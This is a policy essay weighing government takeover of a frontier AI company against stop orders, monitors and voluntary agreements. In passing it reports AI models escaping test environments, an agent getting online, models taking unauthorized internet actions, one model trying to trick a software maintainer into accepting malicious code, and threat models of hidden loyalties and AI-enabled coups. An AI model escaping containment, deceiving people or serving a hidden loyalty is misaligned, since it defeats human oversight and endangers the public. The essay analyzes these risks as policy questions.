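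A few people in the industry have suggested that government might be better placed than private companies to build advanced AI. Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* that "no startup can handle superintelligence". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in March 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

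Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right think tank, argued in the foundation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) that AI might soon automate its own research, and that policymakers needed to act faster than their usual procedures allowed. But he doesn't think this justifies buying the companies. In June 2026 he told Ufberg, in *What AI nationalization could really look like*, that outright ownership was implausible, partly because of the price and partly because the government would probably damage what it was trying to control. He preferred giving the public a share of the profits, and thought soft nationalization was much more likely.

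### Would officials slow the research down?

A company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up. A government can try to make all the companies pause at once, but seizing one of them doesn't make the others pause.

Suppose four companies each have an independent 3% chance (an invented figure, like the others here) of causing a disaster over the next few months. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11.5%. A takeover that made one company perfectly safe would lower this to 8.7%. But if the other three hurried to take its place and their risk rose to 4% each, the total would return to 11.5%. The takeover helps far more if most of the danger comes from the seized company. If that company's risk is 9% and each of the others' is 1%, the takeover cuts the total from 11.7% to 3%.

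In 2026 the danger appeared to be spread across several companies. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot had all reported several cases of AI models breaking out of their test environments. A US takeover of one company would have left the other three running, and the US government has no power to take over Moonshot.

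If the government can order American AI companies to stop, seizing one of them adds something only if officials have a specific reason to distrust that company. For instance, its executives may have hidden a test result or lost control of their own agents. Without such a reason, if its rivals would obey a stop order, the company probably would too.

Officials might also use their new control to speed up AI development. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Aschenbrenner wanted a government project largely to keep the United States ahead of China, and Jay Clayton of the Super Intelligence Force opposes a coordinated slowdown. Officials with these views might pool several companies' chips and cancel any pause the companies had planned.

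Advocates could reply that officials who had seen an alarming model firsthand might change their minds. They could add that Congress could let a state-appointed manager secure and halt a model but not train a new one. Without such a limit, anyone who claims the state would slow down is guessing at one president's priorities.

Adam Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that government ownership would replace competition with political favoritism. He draws on the economist Alfred Kahn, who observed that regulators responsible for an industry tend to protect the companies already in it. Kahn later ran the board that regulated airline routes and prices and concluded that only abolishing it would help passengers.

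Much of Thierer's argument is about lasting ownership, but a takeover of a few weeks would do little harm to competition. Kahn's observation could matter sooner. If the state ran one AI company and regulated the rest, officials would have a motive to excuse risks at their own company that they would punish at a rival.

### Would the weights be safer?

RAND's researchers doubted that companies could protect their weights from the most capable states without government help. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes the leading labs' security as far too weak to withstand such attacks, with serious gaps in both their networks and buildings. It also warns that Beijing could pressure the many Chinese nationals doing frontier research in American labs.

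The government can help protect an AI company without owning it. Security agencies can test the company's defenses, warn it about attackers and help vet its staff while its own managers stay in charge. A takeover would let officials impose measures that the company had refused because they slowed research, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights. That could be valuable, but Congress could require the same measures by law.

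The government's own security record is mixed. In 2017 hackers published attack tools apparently stolen from the National Security Agency. Within weeks, other attackers used one of them in WannaCry, a computer worm that disrupted hospitals across England. State control doesn't reliably contain models either. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded ten cases of models taking unauthorized actions on the internet during its own tests. In one, Anthropic's Mythos tried to trick the maintainer of a software project into accepting malicious code.

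A takeover might improve security over a year or two if the government brought in people and methods that the company lacked, but it probably wouldn't in the first month. A government that fears a theft next week would probably do better to send the company a security team.

### Who would control the most capable model?

A president at least has to win an election, unlike the people who run frontier AI companies. At Anthropic, even the public shareholders can't outvote the founders on most matters.

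But elections are slow. After a takeover in March 2027, the next presidential election would be 20 months away. If research moved at ten times its former pace, those months would bring more than 16 years of progress at the old rate. Until then, the public would depend on Congress and the courts, which can check only what they know about. Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed, and that Harry Truman learned of it only after Roosevelt's death made him president. The government would probably classify much of an emergency AI project too.

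*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, covers the worst version of this problem, in which someone uses advanced AI to seize power. Anyone who seizes power today needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who can refuse. Advanced AI could remove that obstacle in several ways. A leader could replace those people with AI systems trained to be loyal to the leader personally. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that everyone else trusted. Or a small group could keep the best models to itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons while its opponents had nothing comparable.

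A takeover would give a president sole access to a leading model and the authority to retrain it, and official secrecy would make a hidden loyalty in the model harder for anyone else to find. Hammond, who wants the government to use more AI, lists hidden loyalties in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* among the risks of letting untested agents onto government systems.

A company's chief executive could also try to use the model to seize power, with fewer people watching. If that were happening, a government takeover might be the only adequate response, because a stop order would rely on the plotters to obey it. But in ordinary circumstances, a president with a seized model is probably the greater danger, because the president already commands the army and the prosecutors, while a chief executive would have to overcome both.

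Hadshar and Davidson considered a related question for Forethought, whether the West should have a single AGI project. They found arguments on both sides about racing and security, but tentatively opposed a single project because it would concentrate power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly argues that when a private company builds AGI under government rules, each can block the other, and that nationalization would remove the company's veto. At present the government's veto is weak, because it can't block internal work it doesn't know about.

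A milder form of the same worry is that the government would control information. David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, warned of a "Central Government AI" with power over what people read and believe, according to the R Street Institute. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Sacks objected even to partial ownership. A week after that article, he defended the stop order on Fable 5. The two positions are compatible, but an official who wanted to influence a model's answers could use either ownership or stop orders to do it.

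Safeguards could reduce these dangers without ruling out a takeover. *America's Superintelligence Project*, which treats a national project as a serious possibility, calls for checks so that no one person can control it. The government could split control of the encryption keys between the manager and a court-appointed official, let congressional leaders of both parties see the model's test results, and keep buying AI from several companies. An administration improvising a takeover over a weekend might skip these safeguards and would have little reason to add them later.

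### How China and the companies might react

Chinese leaders could see an American seizure of the company as the start of a military project, even if the seizure was meant to stop research. They would have no good way to check, because the equipment for verifying a pause is probably years away. They might then speed up their own program or try to sabotage the American one.

Bostrom expects rivals to have a stronger reason to build their own AGI if the US government runs the American project than if a company they can invest in runs it. China is already competing hard, so a takeover might have little additional effect. The US government could also warn China beforehand that it was halting a specific model, using the superintelligence hotline between the two countries that Hammond's think tank welcomed in October 2026. Chinese officials would be more likely to believe a promise to halt if the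 government stopped every leading American company, because they could see that no American rival was benefiting.

American companies would react too, perhaps long before any takeover. Alex Karp, chief executive of the defense software company Palantir, said in June that he had spent six months telling other technology leaders they would be nationalized, according to Fortune. An executive who believed him would have good reason to describe a breakthrough vaguely, keep it off lists of reportable tests, or move some of the work abroad. Companies volunteer most of what the government knows about rapid capability growth, so the harm from even a modest drop in candor could outweigh the benefits of a takeover.

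Refusing compensation, as Ackerman proposes, would give founders more reason to avoid the government's notice. Paying the full market price would weaken that incentive, but founders who care mainly about control would still prefer not to be noticed.

A better solution might be to tie the threat of takeover to concealment rather than to progress. The law could let the government take over a company that had hidden a dangerous result or defied a stop order, but let a company that reported promptly keep its management. Executives with bad news would then have more to lose by hiding it. This would work only if they trusted the government to leave them in charge even when an honest report was frightening.

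### Bostrom's open global investment model

Bostrom wants governments to go further and make nationalization difficult. In his open global investment model, one or more companies develop AGI under government safety rules, and people and governments worldwide can buy their shares. The host country can still forbid a dangerous product or halt development, but it promises not to seize the companies, impose punitive taxes on them or force out foreign investors.

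In Bostrom's version with a single American company, anyone could buy basic shares, while shares with more votes might go only to citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI. A foreign country could own up to perhaps 20%. Influential people in many countries would then lose money in a seizure, so they would have a reason to oppose one. Rival governments could profit from an American success and have some say in it, so they might feel less need to race. Bostrom concedes that this wouldn't currently make any of them give up their own programs.

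He also argues that the model would be fairer, because a US government project would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. On the Gini index, where 0 means everyone has an equal share and 1 means one person has everything, he gives such a project 0.96, assuming all Americans have equal stakes. Global stock ownership scores about 0.90 to 0.92. This usefully challenges the assumption that public ownership is automatically more equal, but the difference is small. The comparison also equates money with influence, which are separate at Anthropic. Foreigners have been able to buy its shares since November, which gives them a share of the profits but very little control, because the founders can outvote them.

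The protections against seizure are harder to reconcile with safety. Bostrom suggests that a company could keep some of its weights and data centers abroad, so that a government seizing its American property wouldn't get everything, but the extra copies would also give thieves more targets. Another suggestion is to give several countries cryptographic keys and have the data centers run only while enough of them keep sending approval. If nine countries held keys and the data centers needed four approvals, any six countries could shut them down by withholding approval. That might deter a president from seizing the company, but six foreign governments could also use this power in an unrelated dispute.

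Bostrom compares handling an intelligence explosion to a military campaign, which commanders have to direct by judgment because nobody can write the rules fast enough. Rather than rely on ordinary regulation, he proposes that officials work closely with the company through regular meetings with a government task force, representatives inside the company, or an oversight board. These arrangements would take effect much sooner than a worldwide sale of shares, and they don't require anyone to accept the rest of his model.

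### Four lesser measures

Instead of taking over the company, a government could order it to stop a particular activity, place a monitor inside it, ask it to limit itself voluntarily, or rely on terms already set in a contract or statute.

| Measure | Speed | Ease of reversal | Effect on safety | Main opening for abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Days to begin, weeks to secure the weights | Poor; officials may have copied the weights, and staff may have left | Potentially large at one company | The president gains a powerful model |
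| Stop order | Hours | Good; officials can lift it in a day | Blocks a named model or activity; current powers barely reach internal use | Officials can punish a company or bargain for favors |
| State-appointed monitor | Weeks to start, then immediate warnings | Good | Better information, but no direct effect without a power to stop work | The monitor leaks secrets or grows too close to the company |
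| Voluntary agreement | Days, if the companies are willing | Very easy; any company can leave | Covers only what the companies accept | Officials disguise threats as requests |
| Terms settled in advance | Months or years to write, hours to use | Slow to amend | Can cover every leading company | Vague terms give officials too much discretion |

Stop orders have become more popular in Congress since OpenAI's agents escaped. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes lawmakers pushing for "kill switches". Existing orders, including the Fable 5 directive, barely cover internal use. A new law could fix this without changing who runs the company.

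Monitors would help officials decide when to use such an order. Bostrom notes that the Pentagon already stations government employees at defense contractors' plants to check production and quality. At an AI company, monitors could watch training runs and how much research AI was doing. They might become too sympathetic to the people they worked beside, as Kahn's regulators did, so the government could rotate them and have them report to Congress as well as the White House. Monitors would be much more useful if they could stop a run for 24 hours instead of only writing memos.

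Voluntary agreements are quick because nobody has to pass a law or win a lawsuit. A joint pause could raise antitrust problems, since competitors normally can't agree to limit what they produce. But companies that join a voluntary agreement approved under the Defense Production Act get a defense against antitrust claims, even if most of the act has lapsed.

Terms settled in advance would take the longest to arrange, but they could make every other measure faster. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes a RAND strategy that includes "break-glass" plans, which officials would write before a crisis and use only if one came. Choosing what would trigger these plans would be difficult. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that the 25 AI researchers interviewed were divided over regulatory red lines, though most supported more transparency.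 A law might therefore start with disclosure duties and a short list of triggers that almost nobody disputes, such as a model copying itself outside the company.

Governments can also use terms agreed in advance for purposes that nobody intended. Thierer notes that the Trump administration gained special rights over U.S. Steel when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company, then used them to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open. The terms allowed officials to do this to protect jobs. A similar veto over an AI company should list the security risks that justify using it. Otherwise, a future president might use it to change a model's answers.

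### The cryptography request

Events in late 2026 tested how far a voluntary request can go. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography now in use. In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency.

The companies answered publicly on December 5, in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they didn't announce a pause. So within days the government had got tighter secrecy and better safeguards, but apparently not the halt it wanted.

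A government that owned the companies could have imposed the halt, but it is much less clear whether this would have made anyone safer. The NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so it has a reason to keep some weaknesses secret. The WannaCry attack used a Windows flaw that the agency had reportedly known about for years. If only a small team working with the NSA understood the new weaknesses, one agency would have the kind of exclusive access that worries Forethought.

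The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. A pause at two American companies wouldn't stop a Chinese company from finding the same weaknesses, and it could delay work to fix them.

An older precedent for a middle course is the voluntary review system that the NSA set up in the early 1980s, after several years of dispute with academics. Cryptographers could submit papers for review before publication. Researchers kept publishing, and public cryptography went on to protect most of the internet. But the system dealt with people writing papers, not with models that could find hundreds of flaws in a week.

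The request may also affect what companies report next time. Both companies had come forward voluntarily, and the government asked them to stop. They refused and seem to have faced no consequences so far. If the government had responded with a seizure, other companies might have decided not to report their next discovery.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. Neither measure required a government order or court approval.

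The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, then estimated how long the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Its median estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* is two to three days, only about 5% to 7% of the 42 days.

The figure comes from a model of a process that nobody has observed, so the exact number deserves little weight. A large gap between the two periods is still easy to believe. Anthropic's smaller experiments continued, and their results can make the later training run more productive. Other companies also kept working.

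Six extra weeks of security work could still matter a great deal, even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. But pausing only one kind of work may delay those capabilities very little. If a government took over Anthropic and halted only its largest training runs for 12 weeks, the same ratio would imply a delay of four to six days. Halting all of the company's research would cause a longer delay, and halting research at every leading company would cause a longer one still. The government could do either without owning any of the companies, provided it has a lawful stop order and can check that they obey.

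### When each option comes out ahead

A voluntary agreement is the best choice when the companies share the government's fear and can check on each other. It can start before lawyers have settled who has authority, and it leaves the government with no new powers afterward. It works badly if one company thinks it can win by ignoring the agreement, and the government would then need a binding order. Ignoring the agreement becomes more tempting as research speeds up.

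A stop order is better than a takeover when officials can name the dangerous model or activity and believe the company will comply. They can send the same order to several companies on the same day, so no domestic rival gains. If the warning proves wrong, they can withdraw the order with far less damage than a failed takeover would leave. A stop order is a poor choice when the government doesn't know what is happening inside the company, because it may stop the wrong thing.

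That ignorance is the best reason to appoint monitors. They have to be in place before the emergency, because a monitor who arrives during rapid capability growth would spend the first weeks learning how the company works. Even if officials have only three months, it seems more useful to appoint monitors and write stop-order rules at the same time than to prepare to run a company. With a year, Congress could write both into law and settle compensation, court review and an end date.

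A takeover would be safer than the alternatives only in a narrow set of cases. The danger would have to be concentrated in one company, or the government would have to control the others too. Officials would need good evidence that the company's leaders were defying orders, using the model to seize power, hiding the danger, or unable to stop it. The government would also need a team that could secure the model's weights without driving away the people who understood them. Finally, someone outside the president's control would have to be able to see what the new managers were doing and end the takeover.
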